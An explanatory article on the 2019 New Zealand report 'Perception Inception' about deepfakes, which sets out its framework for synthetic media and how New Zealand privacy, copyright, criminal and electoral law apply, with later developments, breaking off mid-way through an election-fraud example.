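# Perception Inception: the 2019 New Zealand report on deepfakes, synthetic media and the law

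## The report and its framework for synthetic media

A deepfake is a realistic video, image or audio recording, made with machine learning, that shows a person doing or saying something they never did or said. The word dates from late 2017, when Reddit users began posting pornographic videos in which software had put the faces of well-known actresses onto other women's bodies. By early 2019, legislators in the United States Senate, New York and California had introduced bills against deepfakes or unauthorised digital copies of people. In New Zealand, Barraclough and Barnes (2019) instead asked, in *Perception Inception*, how much of the problem existing law already covered. They concluded that it covered a good deal, and they advised against hurrying into a new statute. Both conclusions rest on their framework for describing any digital image, video or recording, from a holiday snapshot to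 a forged speech by a prime minister.

Tom Barraclough and Curtis Barnes, whom the NZ Herald described as lawyers turned researchers, were directors of Brainbox Limited, a company set up in 2018. Brainbox described itself in its press release on Scoop, *Resist rushing to new “deepfake” law, study finds*, as a research company and think-tank on law, policy and emerging technologies. The New Zealand Law Foundation contributed $80,250 to the work, according to its *Research on deepfakes released* (2019). A law and technology centre at the University of Otago and a virtual-reality hub in Auckland also supported it. Colin Gavaghan, who wrote the admiring foreword, was not quite an outsider, since he held a chair at Otago named after the foundation.

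Perception Inception came out on 21 May 2019 after nine months of legal research. The pair read statutes, cases and technical papers, and talked to people in industry, academia and government, including makers of synthetic media and specialists in detecting it. They chose not to name the people they spoke to, which makes the report's predictions about technology harder to check, because they rely on those conversations. This has little effect on the legal analysis, which any lawyer can check against the statutes.

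### Deepfakes in 2019

Barraclough and Barnes estimated that a skilled person with a consumer-grade computer needed five to ten minutes of video, or twenty to thirty minutes of audio, to make a fairly realistic imitation of New Zealand's prime minister. Minh Nguyen, a computer scientist at Auckland University of Technology, told the Science Media Centre in *Deepfake and the law* that realistic fake video was hard for most people to produce, but that fake voices were easier and might soon be used in telephone scams.

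Synthetic media had already caused some harm. Websites devoted to deepfake pornography had appeared, and the actress Scarlett Johansson, a frequent target, had tried to get such videos removed and given up. Somebody had invented a Bloomberg journalist, "Maisy Kinsley", and given her a computer-generated face, a personal website and a LinkedIn profile with 195 connections. Her Twitter account followed investors who were betting against Tesla's shares, and at least one of them reported that whoever ran it had tried to get personal information from him.

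The third case came from Gabon. President Ali Bongo had been abroad for months for medical treatment when his government released a New Year's address in which he barely blinked or moved. Opponents called the video a deepfake, and soldiers then attempted a coup. In Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video* (2019), forensics specialist Hany Farid said that something looked wrong, while the detection firm Deeptrace Labs did not believe the video was a deepfake; neither gave a definite answer. Barraclough and Barnes reported Farid's suspicion but left out Deeptrace's view, which has held up better. According to MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad*, forensic analysis has not shown the video to be a deepfake, and make-up, poor health and cosmetic surgery most likely explain how Bongo looked. This does not undermine Barraclough and Barnes's argument that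 the mere existence of the technology was enough to create the doubt.

*Perception Inception* also predicted that within five years most internet users would regularly consume realistic artefacts with no relationship to reality. That was somewhat early. In the June 2024 poll behind Ofcom's *A deep dive into deepfakes that demean, defraud and disinform* (2024), 43% of people in the United Kingdom aged 16 and over said they had seen a deepfake in the previous six months, though half of the British social media users in Which?'s *Ultra realistic deepfakes herald the next generation of scams* believed they saw deepfake videos at least once a day. Such figures are rough, since 70% of the people Which? tested failed to sort the real clips from the fake ones.

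### Why a framework

Barraclough and Barnes decided against studying synthetic media through invented cases, a common method among lawyers examining a new technology. In such a case, a forged video of a minister might appear the night before an election, and the analyst would work out who could sue whom. They rejected this method partly because the synthetic element in these stories tends to be dispensable. In one real fraud, three conmen took more than eight million euros by impersonating the French foreign minister with make-up and a replica of his office, so a hypothetical about a deepfaked minister would mostly illustrate the law of fraud.

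People also combine these tools in unplanned ways, so analysing one hypothetical case helps only when the same facts recur. New tools were appearing almost daily during the research. Developers have commercial reasons to present each one as unprecedented, and a lawyer who believes them will assume that no existing rule applies. Perception Inception therefore poses questions meant to outlast any list of products: whether a given tool is a synthetic media technology, how far it differs from older tools, which laws already restrict its use, how anyone could detect misuse and enforce those laws, and whether the law already provides for its effects.

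The drawback of using a framework is that the analyst can stop at classification, without having to decide who would win an invented case between a plaintiff and a defendant. Perception Inception acknowledges that it mostly does not judge whether each law is adequate. It applies its framework to some sixteen examples, including noise-cancelling headphones, a hologram and an oil painting (which does not qualify because it is not digital), but these are all devices and outputs rather than disputes.

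### Categories, conditions and harms

The framework begins by defining synthetic media very broadly as, in essence, audiovisual information in digital form. A synthetic media technology is anything that does at least one of three things.

- **Capture** technologies detect light or sound and convert it into digital data. A phone camera does this, and so does a laser scanner that measures a room.
- **Manipulation** technologies change digital data or generate it. Photoshop is the authors' standard example; music software and game animation also belong here.
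- **Display** technologies turn data back into light or sound that a person can see or hear. The category includes screens and loudspeakers, and also the files themselves.

Perception Inception puts files under "display", although a file on a hard disk displays nothing, to match New Zealand statutes. The Privacy Act 1993 and the Crimes Act 1961 both define a "document" to include stored material that a machine can reproduce. Under this approach, an artefact, the report's word for a particular image, recording or video, exists as soon as its file exists, before anybody has looked at it.

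The categories overlap. A digital camera must process its sensor readings to produce a visible picture, so capturing an image also involves manipulating it. *Perception Inception* accepts this and treats the balance between capture and manipulation as a question of fact in each case. It aims to preserve the possibility of an artefact whose maker captured nothing.

Three conditions then describe how people deal with artefacts. The most important is **veridicality**, the degree to which an artefact appears to be a reliable record of something that happened. A realistic picture implies that a camera took it and that the light on the screen closely matches the light that reached the lens. Viewers tend to overlook the software in between. The test is whether a reasonable person would believe, given the context, that a camera or microphone had recorded the thing. Context matters because people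 bring different expectations to security footage and to an advertisement. The term can be confusing because "veridical" ordinarily means truthful, and *Perception Inception* itself calls deepfakes "non-veridical" while holding that they score high on veridicality. The condition is easier to understand if read as "looks recorded".

**Multiplicity** is the involvement of many people and tools in one artefact. For example, one person may take and post a photograph, a second may edit it, a third may add the edited copy to a training set, and a fourth may use the resulting model to deceive someone. Each may have a different purpose, and it becomes hard to say who is responsible for what. **Dissemination** is sharing, which *Perception Inception* separates from making or keeping an artefact. Sharing usually involves some manipulation too, because social media sites compress uploaded videos, but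 the report treats the distinction as worthwhile because a forgery that never leaves its maker's computer does different, and usually less, damage.

The harms follow the same sequence. Some come from creation, as when a person films another in secret or copies a photograph without permission. Others come from content. New Zealand law, for example, bans certain objectionable material whether or not the events it shows took place. Harms of dissemination, most plainly defamation, arise when somebody shares the artefact. *Perception Inception* suggests that lawyers start by identifying the harm to prevent or remedy, then work backwards.

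### A face-swap video, step by step

Suppose a man wants to damage a former colleague's reputation. He downloads two hundred photographs from her public Instagram account and trains face-swapping software on them. As Nguyen explained to the Science Media Centre, a neural network learns the features of two faces and then maps the expressions of one onto the other. The man uses the software to put her face on an actor who pockets an envelope of cash in a television drama.

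Her friends captured the photographs on their phones, over several years and for other reasons, and a film crew captured the scene. His part is entirely manipulation. The finished file is a display artefact that looks recorded, so a viewer will suppose that a camera caught this woman taking money. If he adds a caption saying that it is real, that is a further deception, separate from the video. A caption calling it a parody would weaken the impression, at least until somebody reposts the clip without it.

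The example illustrates multiplicity because the friends, the colleague, the actor, the production company, the software's developers and the man himself all contributed, and most of them did nothing wrong. When he finishes the video, the possible harms come from creating it. He has used the woman's photographs for a purpose she never agreed to, and perhaps infringed copyright in the photographs and the drama. If the scene were of a kind the law prohibits outright, its content would be a separate ground for complaint. When he posts the video, her reputation suffers and she has different complaints, some of them against people who only passed it on. Barraclough and Barnes point out that the stages can be completely separate. A researcher might make the same video with the woman's consent and harm nobody, and a stranger might then circulate it with no explanation.

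An ordinary smartphone photograph of the same woman is also synthetic media under the definition. The phone may have combined readings from several sensors, filtered out noise and removed red-eye. But one person took the photograph, when and where she was present, and the software largely preserved the relationship between the scene and the picture. Any complaint about how it was made would concern the capture, specifically whether the photographer should have been photographing her there.

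A generative adversarial network (GAN) pairs two neural networks, one producing images and the other trying to tell them from real ones, until the output passes for a photograph. The cover of *Perception Inception* is a mosaic of faces made this way, and a note inside says that none of them depicts a real person. The "Maisy Kinsley" persona used the same kind of face without disclosing it. The comparison supports the report's view that the problem with a GAN face is deceptive sharing, but the report goes too far in saying that such a face is harmless until then. The network learned from large collections of pictures, many of them photographs of actual people, and the report's own account of multiplicity includes those people in the chain behind the image. They may or may not have a legal complaint, but the framework gives no reason to rule one out at the start.

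### What "manipulated" can and cannot tell a lawyer

*Perception Inception* argues that all digital media is manipulated to some degree, so no policy can rest on a division between real and fake. One of its examples is the first image of a black hole, which astronomers released in April 2019, a month before the report was published. Eight radio telescopes around the world recorded waves 1.3 millimetres long, which are invisible to the eye, and supercomputers combined petabytes of the resulting data into a picture. Few images have gone through more processing, yet scientists rely on it for further research. The report also cites the reversing display in a new car, which shows the vehicle from above although there is no camera overhead. Software assembles the view from several cameras around the bodywork, and drivers trust it to help them avoid obstacles.

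An artefact can be manipulated and still be reliable, so Barraclough and Barnes want policymakers to ask how much it was manipulated and how that affected its reliability for its purpose. That seems right, but the black hole image is credible because the astronomers explained how they made it and other scientists could examine the method. Most pictures lack that kind of explanation and scrutiny, as does a video forwarded to someone's phone.

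If every digital photograph is synthetic media, the label alone cannot determine whether an artefact is lawful, so the framework draws finer distinctions. A rule against secret filming applies to the person who held the camera, but not to someone who only swapped a woman's face into a video. She needs a rule about the use of her photographs. The framework also separates the maker of an artefact from the people who repost it, and a forgery kept on a hard disk from one in circulation. It also shows when authenticity is irrelevant. Perception Inception found that New Zealand law generally does not require a court to establish how an artefact was made, which spares many complainants the cost of a forensic expert.

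The framework works less well on deceptions that involve no digital trickery. Perception Inception calls an artefact fit for its purpose when the light on the screen corresponds reliably to the light the camera captured. A phone recording of a conman in make-up at a replica of a minister's desk passes that test, because the camera accurately recorded a staged scene. The framework also has no obvious place for the problem raised by the Gabon video. Its veridicality condition deals with viewers who trust a recording too much, but if that recording was genuine, the damage came from viewers who doubted it. The report discusses this danger, but outside the framework.

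Even if all media is manipulated, some definitions of a deepfake remain possible. A bill that Senator Ben Sasse introduced in the United States in 2018 defined a deep fake as a record that would "falsely appear to a reasonable observer" to be authentic evidence of what someone said or did. That definition excludes an ordinary snapshot, however much the phone has sharpened it, and its "reasonable observer" closely resembles the reasonable person in Perception Inception. Donald Matheson, a media scholar at the University of Canterbury, similarly suggested to the Science Media Centre that media producers and platforms should mark files altered so far "that claims about the real are affected". To answer definitions like these, Perception Inception needs its other argument, that falsity depends on context. "One person's great satire is another person's deceptive factual record," Barraclough told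 the NZ Herald. On the report's view, a court can usually decide whether a video was satire or deception only afterwards, by looking at who showed it to whom and what they led the viewer to believe.

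## Privacy and copyright law as control over a person's likeness

Barraclough and Barnes thought that, for most deepfakes of real people, a lawyer could start with privacy and leave the argument about satire and deception until later. They understood privacy law as protecting people's dignity and their control over how they appear to others, and a false picture can take away that control as easily as a true one. The lawyer would therefore ask whether the video is about an identifiable person and what somebody did with it. Its accuracy would matter later, when a tribunal assesses how much harm it did. Barraclough and Barnes wanted Parliament to fill any gaps by extending the privacy statutes, not by giving people property rights in their own faces.

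### False information about a real person

The Privacy Act 1993, in force when Perception Inception was published, set out "information privacy principles" for handling personal information, meaning information about an identifiable individual. These applied to "agencies", which included companies, government bodies and ordinary people, but not news media doing news work. A breach became an interference with privacy if it caused harm, such as financial loss or significant humiliation.

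Barraclough and Barnes argued that a deepfake of a woman taking a bribe is personal information about her, even though she never took one. They reasoned from principles 6 and 7, which let people see what an agency holds about them and ask for corrections. If the definition of personal information excluded false information, an agency could refuse to correct a false record because it was false. They therefore read the definition as covering information that "purports to be" about someone. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner has since drawn the same inference from principle 7 in its *Privacy Commissioner's submission to the Social Services Committee* (2026). But the argument shows only that a forged video is personal information in the hands of whoever holds it, and doesn't settle whether forging it breaks any principle.

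Privacy principles 1 to 4 restrict how agencies collect information, so whether they cover generating synthetic media depends largely on the word "collect". Barraclough and Barnes suggested that collecting could include generating, relying on *Armfield v Naughton* (2014), in which the Human Rights Review Tribunal read the word broadly enough to include surveillance. *Armfield* is only modest support, because a surveillance camera records something that is already there. Their reading suits principle 1, under which an agency needs a lawful and necessary purpose, but it fits badly with principle 2, which would require an agency to create information "from the individual concerned". If generating is not collecting, the complainant must rely on principle 5, under which agencies must guard information against unauthorised use or modification. That gives little protection against an agency that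 manipulates photographs it already has authority to use.

Another difficulty is that the Privacy Act relaxes several principles for publicly available information, and anyone in the street can see a person's face. Barraclough and Barnes argued that a woman's appearance may be public, but a new video of her doing something she never did was not available to anybody before its maker produced it. This seems right about the video, but it gives less protection to the Instagram photographs used to make it, which are publicly available. And once the forger posts the video on an open website, people who repost it can say that they found it in a public source. They would then have to show that sharing it was not unfair or unreasonable, a condition that Parliament added in 2015.

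Section 56 exempted individuals who collected or held information for their personal, family or household affairs, which covered much amateur deepfake-making. The 2015 changes limited this exemption too, so that it did not apply where the collection, use or disclosure would be "highly offensive to an ordinary reasonable person". A man who put a colleague's face into pornography for his own viewing would probably lose the exemption, but he would probably keep it if he only made a video of her singing off-key at an office party that never happened.

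### A fabricated video of a job applicant

Suppose a nurse applies for a job at a private hospital, and somebody anonymously emails the hospital a fabricated video of her stealing drugs from a ward. The hospital has not collected the video, because it never asked for it, but it does hold the video, so the principles on holding and using information still apply.

Under principle 8, the hospital must take reasonable steps to check that the video is accurate and not misleading before using it. Barraclough and Barnes thought the simplest check was to show the applicant the video and ask her about it. They expected what counts as reasonable to change as fakes improved.

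If nobody asks her about the video but she hears a rumour of it, she can request it under principle 6. The hospital might try to withhold it as "evaluative material", an exception for opinions compiled solely to judge someone's suitability for a job or similar benefit. Barraclough and Barnes doubted that this would succeed, because the sender offered the video as a record of fact and the hospital would have to prove that the exception applied.

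Once the nurse has seen the video, she can ask for a correction under principle 7. Correcting a video is an odd idea, and *Perception Inception* raises the question of whether people might demand retouched versions of unflattering photographs. For the nurse, a workable correction might be a statement attached to the file, perhaps also on video, saying that the theft never happened. If the hospital refuses, she can complain to the Privacy Commissioner, who can summon witnesses and question them on oath about where the video came from.

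These rights give her substantial protection, but only if she finds out about the video. An employer who believes it and sends a standard rejection letter has breached principle 8, but she may never learn that there was anything to request. The hospital is also her easiest target, since the forger may be impossible to identify.

### Hosking, Holland and the expectation of privacy

A person can also sue in tort, the law of civil wrongs. In December 2002 Simon Runting photographed the broadcaster Michael Hosking's eighteen-month-old twins for the magazine *New Idea!* while their mother pushed them along an Auckland street. The parents sought an injunction. In *Hosking v Runting* (2004), three of the five judges in New Zealand's Court of Appeal accepted that people could sue over publicity given to private facts. The claimant must have a reasonable expectation of privacy in those facts, and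 the publicity must be highly offensive to a reasonable person. Legitimate public concern is a defence. But all five judges dismissed the Hoskings' appeal, because the photographs showed only what a passer-by could have seen. The leading judgment also rejected any claim for the "unauthorized representation of one's image".

*C v Holland* (2012) extended privacy law to a case in which nothing had been published. Holland had filmed a woman in a bathroom, partly undressed or naked, and shown the clips to nobody. According to Tomlinson (2012), in *Case law New Zealand C v Holland court recognises intrusion on seclusion*, he pleaded guilty to a criminal charge and had to pay NZ$1,000 for emotional harm. The woman then sued, and the High Court recognised a tort of intrusion upon seclusion. Price, who had advocated the change, said a claimant must prove an intentional, unauthorised intrusion into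 intimate activity, space or affairs that breaches a reasonable expectation of privacy and is highly offensive.

Barraclough and Barnes used both cases mainly for the judges' reasoning about dignity and autonomy and their confidence that courts can apply open-ended tests. They argued that the *Hosking* street photographs differ from a deepfake because the photographed scene really was public, while a fabricated scene never took place and so was never public. They also argued that a court should judge the whole representation instead of separating out the face.

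This avoids one obstacle in *Hosking* but not another, which is that the Court of Appeal of New Zealand described private facts as those known to some people but not to the world at large. Nobody knows an invented event as a fact, and it is not private merely because it never happened in public. *Holland* requires an intrusion, and a man who makes a face-swap from Instagram pictures has not intruded into a private space such as a bathroom.

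In 1960 the American scholar William Prosser divided privacy into four torts: intrusion, publicity about private life, publicity that puts someone in a false light, and appropriation of a name or likeness. Barraclough and Barnes cite this as evidence that misuse of a likeness has long belonged to privacy law. But it also complicates their argument, because HGM Legal's *Deepfakes and style mimicking* notes that New Zealand has adopted only the first two, alongside defamation. The other two, false light and appropriation, fit deepfakes much better.

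*Perception Inception*'s most ambitious proposal is that there may be "no such thing as an unreasonable expectation of privacy" against someone building the capacity to generate another person's likeness. On this view, training a model of someone's face or voice without their consent wrongs them, even before the model is used to make a video. The view has some merit, because whoever holds such a model can make an unlimited number of recordings, and *Holland* shows that a court may give a remedy before anything circulates.

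But Barraclough and Barnes limit the expectation to capacities used or built in a way that "impermissibly undermines" dignity and autonomy. This leaves open what is impermissible, so a court would still have to decide case by case, and the word "always" adds little. The proposal suits cases where a forger trains a model on one victim. With a general image generator, the forger may just upload a photograph, and the company that built the system may never have heard of the person in it. The expectation would then have to bind the company for a capacity it has over nearly everyone. Barraclough and Barnes offered the idea for public debate, and it is weak as a statement of existing law.

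### Erasure, consent and cost

*Perception Inception* notes that neither the Privacy Act 1993 nor the bill then before Parliament contained a right to erasure, so a person could not simply require an agency to delete a deepfake.

Consent can also weaken a person's control over her likeness. Suppose a woman licenses her face to a company for advertisements. Barraclough and Barnes thought the resulting images would remain information about her, and the Human Rights Review Tribunal had held in 2015 that an agency could not contract out of the Privacy Act. But she could agree to very broad uses over a long period, and the Act offered no obvious way to narrow that consent later. If she tried to withdraw it, the company might treat this as a breach of contract. Clear labelling would weaken her position further, because viewers would not take the images as a record of something she did. In the same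 way, a recording of an actor murdered as Julius Caesar is information about his performance, not about how he died.

Such a licence now exists. AJ Park's *How New Zealand is tackling AI and likeness* (2025) describes how the telecommunications company Skinny created an AI-generated mascot from Liz, a customer who had won a competition. Skinny can make new advertisements featuring her image. If Liz disliked one, her contract would probably matter more than the privacy principles.

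Barraclough and Barnes expected the torts to help few victims, because suing is expensive and the sums at stake would seldom justify a court case. The case law supports this view, since the High Court's 2019 decision in *Henderson v Walker* was the first successful privacy case since 2012, according to *Seizure of a director's personal information by a liquidator* (2019).

### The case against publicity rights

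A publicity right, familiar from the United States, is a property-like right to control commercial use of one's name, face or voice. Barraclough and Barnes advised New Zealand not to adopt one, mainly because they thought other laws already protected the interests behind it. They also saw no consistent way to decide where a person's "audiovisual profile" ends, such as whether it includes an impression or a voice that merely sounds similar. They preferred to regulate particular artefacts and uses, although they conceded that a tribunal would face the same difficulty in deciding whether an artefact is "about" someone.

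Property law also complicates control over a person's likeness. In the *Dixon* litigation, New Zealand's Court of Appeal and Supreme Court disagreed about whether digital CCTV footage was property. A publicity right in a person's face could also overlap with someone else's copyright in a file that shows it.

For commercial misuse, Barraclough and Barnes relied on the Fair Trading Act 1986, which prohibits misleading conduct in trade, including false claims that a person endorses a product. The Act covers a deepfake of a celebrity recommending an investment, but not one made by a malicious ex-partner who is not in trade. It probably also does not stop an advertiser from imitating a singer's voice while saying plainly that the singer has nothing to do with the product. A publicity right might well reach that advertiser, so the Act is a narrower substitute for such a right than Barraclough and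 Barnes imply.

Perception Inception accepts that a property right in a person's likeness has one advantage, since heirs can inherit it, but suggests that copyright or a wider law of privacy for the dead could achieve the same result. Parliament has not widened privacy law in this way. The current Privacy Act defines an individual as a natural person "other than a deceased natural person", so its general protection does not cover deepfakes of the dead.

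### Copyright in the ingredients

Copyright was the only form of property that Barraclough and Barnes wanted to apply to synthetic media. Under the Copyright Act 1994, the owner of an original work has the exclusive right to copy it and communicate it to the public, and "copying" includes storing a work digitally. Someone who downloads a photograph and feeds it into face-swapping software may therefore infringe copyright before producing anything.

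However, the claim belongs to the copyright owner, who is often not the person in the picture. A woman may own the copyright in her selfies, but a friend or a newspaper may own it in other photographs of her. Copyright can help her remove a deepfake only if it was made from pictures whose copyright she owns, however humiliating the deepfake is.

Barraclough and Barnes spent much of the chapter matching the Act's definitions to their categories. A "photograph" is a recording of light or other radiation, which resembles their category of capture. A "computer-generated" work is one without a human author, and the law treats whoever made the necessary arrangements as its author. That could give the maker of a deepfake copyright in it. However, a work is not original to the extent that it copies or infringes another, and they pointed out that such copying is hard to prove when a system has learned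 from a large database.

Perception Inception also suggests that the right to make an "adaptation" could cover digital manipulation. The definition it quotes covers literary, dramatic and musical works and computer programs, but not photographs or films, so the owner of a manipulated photograph would have a stronger claim for copying than for adaptation. The report recommends that the government's copyright review take account of the many people and tools that can be involved in making one artefact. It also calls for research into what happens when someone authorises a generative model of themselves.

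The copyright reforms announced since then address other issues. On 26 May 2026, the government said it would proceed with changes required by trade agreements with the United Kingdom and the European Union, including longer copyright terms and stronger protection for digital locks, according to MBIE's *Updates to the Copyright Act*. Parliament must pass them by May 2028. The British Copyright Council's *New Zealand copyright update* reports that the package will also include an exception for parody and satire. This may help a satirist who uses film footage in a deepfake, but it gives the person depicted no new rights.

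### Privacy law since 2019

Barraclough and Barnes expected their analysis to hold under the replacement privacy statute, and it largely does. New Zealand's *Privacy Act 2020*, most of which took effect on 1 December 2020, keeps the core definition of personal information but now defines collecting as taking "any step to seek or obtain" information. Someone who generates a video arguably obtains it, but the definition still does not mention creation. The Act expressly applies to overseas agencies doing business in New Zealand, even if they have no office there or receive no payment, so it could cover foreign deepfake services.

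*Perception Inception* recommended that the Privacy Commissioner start a public discussion about whether people can reasonably expect others not to make synthetic media of them without consent. The Commissioner's office has since done related work, though none of it put that question to the public. It issued guidance on AI tools, and in August 2025 it confirmed that photographs identifying someone are personal information, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Privacy Commissioner released guidance on use of images under Privacy Act* (2025). In February 2026 it joined about sixty other authorities in the *Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy*, which called on organisations to build safeguards and respond quickly to removal requests.

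By June 2026 the Office of the Privacy Commissioner was telling Parliament that the Privacy Act needed amendment and "cannot alone adequately address harms from deepfakes". Its submission supported a bill on sexual deepfakes and called for further policy work on synthetic media generally. The office agreed that an intimate deepfake could, at least sometimes, be offensive enough that the household exemption would not apply. But it understood that individuals make most such images, and the Act's duties generally do not apply to individuals. The Act also still lacked a right to erasure and civil financial penalties, and its preferred method, conciliation between the parties, could harm a victim. The office thus accepts much of Barraclough and Barnes's reading of the Act but is considerably less confident than they were that the Act can address deepfakes.

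Others have proposed new rights over likeness. *Face Value* (2024), a paper from Victoria University of Wellington, advocates an appropriation tort based on dignity, which would fill the gap left by *Hosking* without turning a face into property. The proposal fits Barraclough and Barnes's preference for privacy, but fits less well with their confidence in existing law. Victoria University of Wellington's *Deepfakes can ruin lives and livelihoods* (2025) identifies useful ideas in the United States' No Fakes Bill, which would let ordinary people as well as celebrities seek damages and injunctions over unlicensed digital replicas. It also warns that the protection may be illusory, because a replica must be "readily identifiable" as a particular person and the threshold for that is unclear. Barraclough and Barnes had raised much the same problem of boundaries. When Denmark announced plans for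 property rights in faces and voices, the copyright lawyer Rick Shera doubted that they would make a difference, according to Newstalk ZB's *Denmark allowing people to copyright own features in bid to tackle deepfakes* (2025).

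## Criminal, online-harm and electoral law applied to deepfakes

Barraclough and Barnes thought fifteen legal regimes and sets of guidelines might apply to synthetic media. Besides privacy and copyright law, these include the Crimes Act 1961, the Electoral Act 1993 and social media companies' own rules. The count is approximate, and Brainbox's press release on Scoop put it at sixteen or more.

| Regime | Harm it reaches |
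|---|---|
| Privacy Act 1993 | Misuse of information about an identifiable person, including false information |
| New Zealand Bill of Rights Act 1990 | None directly; it protects expression and so limits the other regimes |
| Broadcasting Act 1989 | Inaccurate, unfair or intrusive items on radio and television |
| Electoral Act 1993 | Knowingly false statements meant to sway voters just before a poll |
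| Films, Videos, and Publications Classification Act 1993 | Objectionable content, such as child sexual exploitation or extreme cruelty |
| Defamation | Damage to reputation from something shown to a third person |
| Media Council guidelines | Misleading or intrusive material in newspapers, magazines and news websites |
| Human Rights Act 1993 | Incitement of racial hostility, and racial harassment |
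| Crimes Act 1961 | Fraud, blackmail, fabricated evidence and certain intimate images |
| Harmful Digital Communications Act 2015 | Serious emotional distress from electronic communications |
| Harassment Act 1997 | Distress or fear from a pattern of behaviour |
| Fair Trading Act 1986 and advertising standards | Misleading conduct in trade, including false endorsements |
| Copyright Act 1994 | Unauthorised copying of the photographs, films and recordings in an artefact |
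| Evidence Act 2006 | Unreliable recordings in court |
| Social media platform guidelines | Whatever a platform's own rules forbid |

Unlike most of these regimes, the intimate image offences may depend on how an artefact was made, which matters for pornographic deepfakes.

### Sexual deepfakes and the Crimes Act

Sections 216H to 216J of the Crimes Act prohibit making, possessing or publishing an "intimate visual recording". Section 216G defines this as a visual recording, such as a photograph, videotape or digital image, "made in any medium using any device" without the knowledge or consent of its subject. The recording must show either someone who, in a place where people reasonably expect privacy, is naked, in underwear, having sex, showering, dressing or using the toilet, or someone's intimate parts, filmed from beneath or through clothing.

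A man who hides a camera in a changing room plainly makes an intimate visual recording, but it is much less clear that a man makes one by putting a woman's face from her Instagram account on a pornographic performer's body. Nobody filmed the woman undressed, and she may never have been in the room shown. Barraclough and Barnes also found no sign in the policy history that the offence was meant for images like this.

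*Perception Inception* nevertheless argues that a prosecutor would be justified in bringing a charge. The words "any medium" and "any device" are wide enough to include software. Most of the other statutes it examines do not tie the word "recording" to a camera or microphone, and a recording "of" a person in a private place could mean one that depicts a person there. The report also argues that a deepfake and an ordinary digital photograph differ only in degree, so the section gives little basis for separating them. This last argument is the weakest because it relies on the report's own definition of synthetic media. A judge would want to know what Parliament meant by a recording, and most people would say that a recording has to capture something that was really there.

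To address deepfakes that put a woman's face on a performer's body, Barraclough and Barnes pointed to the wording of section 216G. Its opening words refer to "the person who is the subject of the recording", but the later paragraphs refer to "a person" who is naked. The subject could therefore be the woman who never consented, and the naked person could be the performer. However, the performer would then have to be somewhere that people expect privacy, and a film set with a crew may not qualify. This reading also doesn't help when software generates the whole body, because there is no second person.

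The wording is hard to interpret because it leaves the purpose of the offence unclear. A face-swap falls outside the offence if Parliament wanted to stop people from pointing cameras into private places, but should fall inside it if the aim was to stop people from making sexual images of others without their consent. That second aim should perhaps also cover a clip that a woman willingly filmed and a stranger later altered. Barraclough and Barnes asked Parliament to amend section 216G to clarify whether it is primarily about capturing images or manipulating them. They wanted interested people to be consulted first, because the section carries criminal penalties and broad drafting could infringe freedom of expression. They particularly valued the experience of people who work on image-based abuse, and mentioned Netsafe, New Zealand's online safety organisation. This was the only change to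 a criminal offence among their formal recommendations. Laura McClure, a member of Parliament, later took up the same problem in a bill on sexual deepfakes.

Whether section 216G covers synthetic images matters most for images that are never shared. If it does, a person commits an offence by making such an image or knowingly keeping it, even if they show it to nobody. If it doesn't, they may commit no offence until they share the image or threaten to.

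### Posting an untrue image

When someone posts a pornographic face-swap of a woman, a court applying the Harmful Digital Communications Act usually does not have to decide whether it is an intimate visual recording. The Act applies to anyone who posts "any information, whether truthful or untruthful, about the victim", and the face-swap is untruthful information about the woman. The Act also covers a message that only the victim receives, whereas defamation requires publication to somebody else.

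A victim can ask the District Court to order the poster to take the material down, publish a correction or apology, or give the victim a right of reply. The court considers ten "communication principles", including that a digital communication should not be indecent, be grossly offensive to a reasonable person in the victim's position, or make a false allegation. Barraclough and Barnes suggested that a realistic video could make a false allegation without any caption. If fabricated footage shows a man committing a robbery, viewers will take it as a claim that he did. They were less hopeful about the remedies, because an apology is unlikely to reach as many people as the video did, and a New Zealand court may be unable to do much once copies have spread to other countries.

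The Act defines harm as "serious emotional distress". Its criminal offence, in section 22, requires that the poster intended to cause such harm and that the victim suffered it. This test is hard to meet for sexual deepfakes, because a man who posts one on a forum for strangers to enjoy may hope that the woman never finds out, and if she doesn't, she suffers no distress. But a court can take repetition into account. Barraclough and Barnes gave the example of posting a new deepfake of the same person every day, which might become harmful even if each video is innocuous.

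*Perception Inception* also notes that the Act does not apply to a person who makes a deepfake and keeps it to himself, but may apply to someone who has made nothing. A man might message a woman that he has a sexual video of her, or a model of her face and voice that he can animate as he likes. The message may cause serious distress whether or not the video or model exists. In Newshub's *Experts concerned over the rise of deepfake technology* (2022), Arran Hunt, a lawyer specialising in technology, still found the Act ambiguous, saying it was unclear whether creating sexualised deepfakes was an offence.

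### Fraud, blackmail and altered documents

The law applies more clearly when somebody uses a deepfake for gain. Section 240 of the Crimes Act makes it an offence, punishable by up to seven years in prison, to obtain property or another benefit, or to cause loss, by deception. The deceiver must intend to deceive and must either know that the representation is false or be reckless about whether it is. A cloned voice that persuades a clerk to pay a false invoice is a false representation, just as a forged letter would be. Section 237, the blackmail offence, covers someone who demands money for not releasing a sexual deepfake. Barraclough and Barnes thought it did not matter whether the material the blackmailer threatens to disclose is true.

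Section 258 makes it an offence, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to alter a document, or make one that wholly or partly reproduces another, with intent to obtain something by deception or to cause loss. A stored file counts as a document, so the offence is complete as soon as the file exists. Barraclough and Barnes considered the section closely suited to manipulation technologies. It probably suits a face-swap made from existing clips better than a fully generated voice, which may neither alter nor reproduce any earlier document. These offences also do not easily cover someone who only wants to humiliate a person, without gaining anything or causing the victim loss.

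### A fake video on the eve of an election

Barraclough and Barnes decided against studying synthetic media through invented cases but made an exception for elections. In their scenario, a high-quality fake video showing the opposition leader in a demeaning situation appears the day before a general election. Thousands of voters watch it on social media. Investigators do not have time to prove that it is fake, tell voters so and find out where it came from.

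Section 199A of the Electoral Act makes publishing certain false statements a "corrupt practice". Barraclough and Barnes divided the offence into seven elements.

1. There must be a statement. The Act defines the word to include pictures, visual images and gestures, so a video qualifies, as a synthetic voice recording probably would.
2. The statement must be false. The leader never did what the video shows, and it makes no difference that all digital video involves some manipulation.
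3. It must be false "in a material particular". A judge would decide this on the facts, but a video made to disgrace a party leader is unlikely to be false only in some trivial way.
4. The person publishing it must know that it is false. The forger almost always will. Barraclough and Barnes could imagine an exception only where automated software had produced the video with hardly any human oversight.
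5. The person must publish or republish it, or arrange for someone to do so. Publishing means bringing it to anyone's notice by almost any means other than speaking face to face, so a social media post is enough.
6. All of this must happen during the "specified period", which in 2019 began two days before polling day and ended when the polls closed.
7. The person must intend to influence somebody's vote. Barraclough and Barnes thought a court could often infer this from the effort involved, the video's content and realism, and the context.

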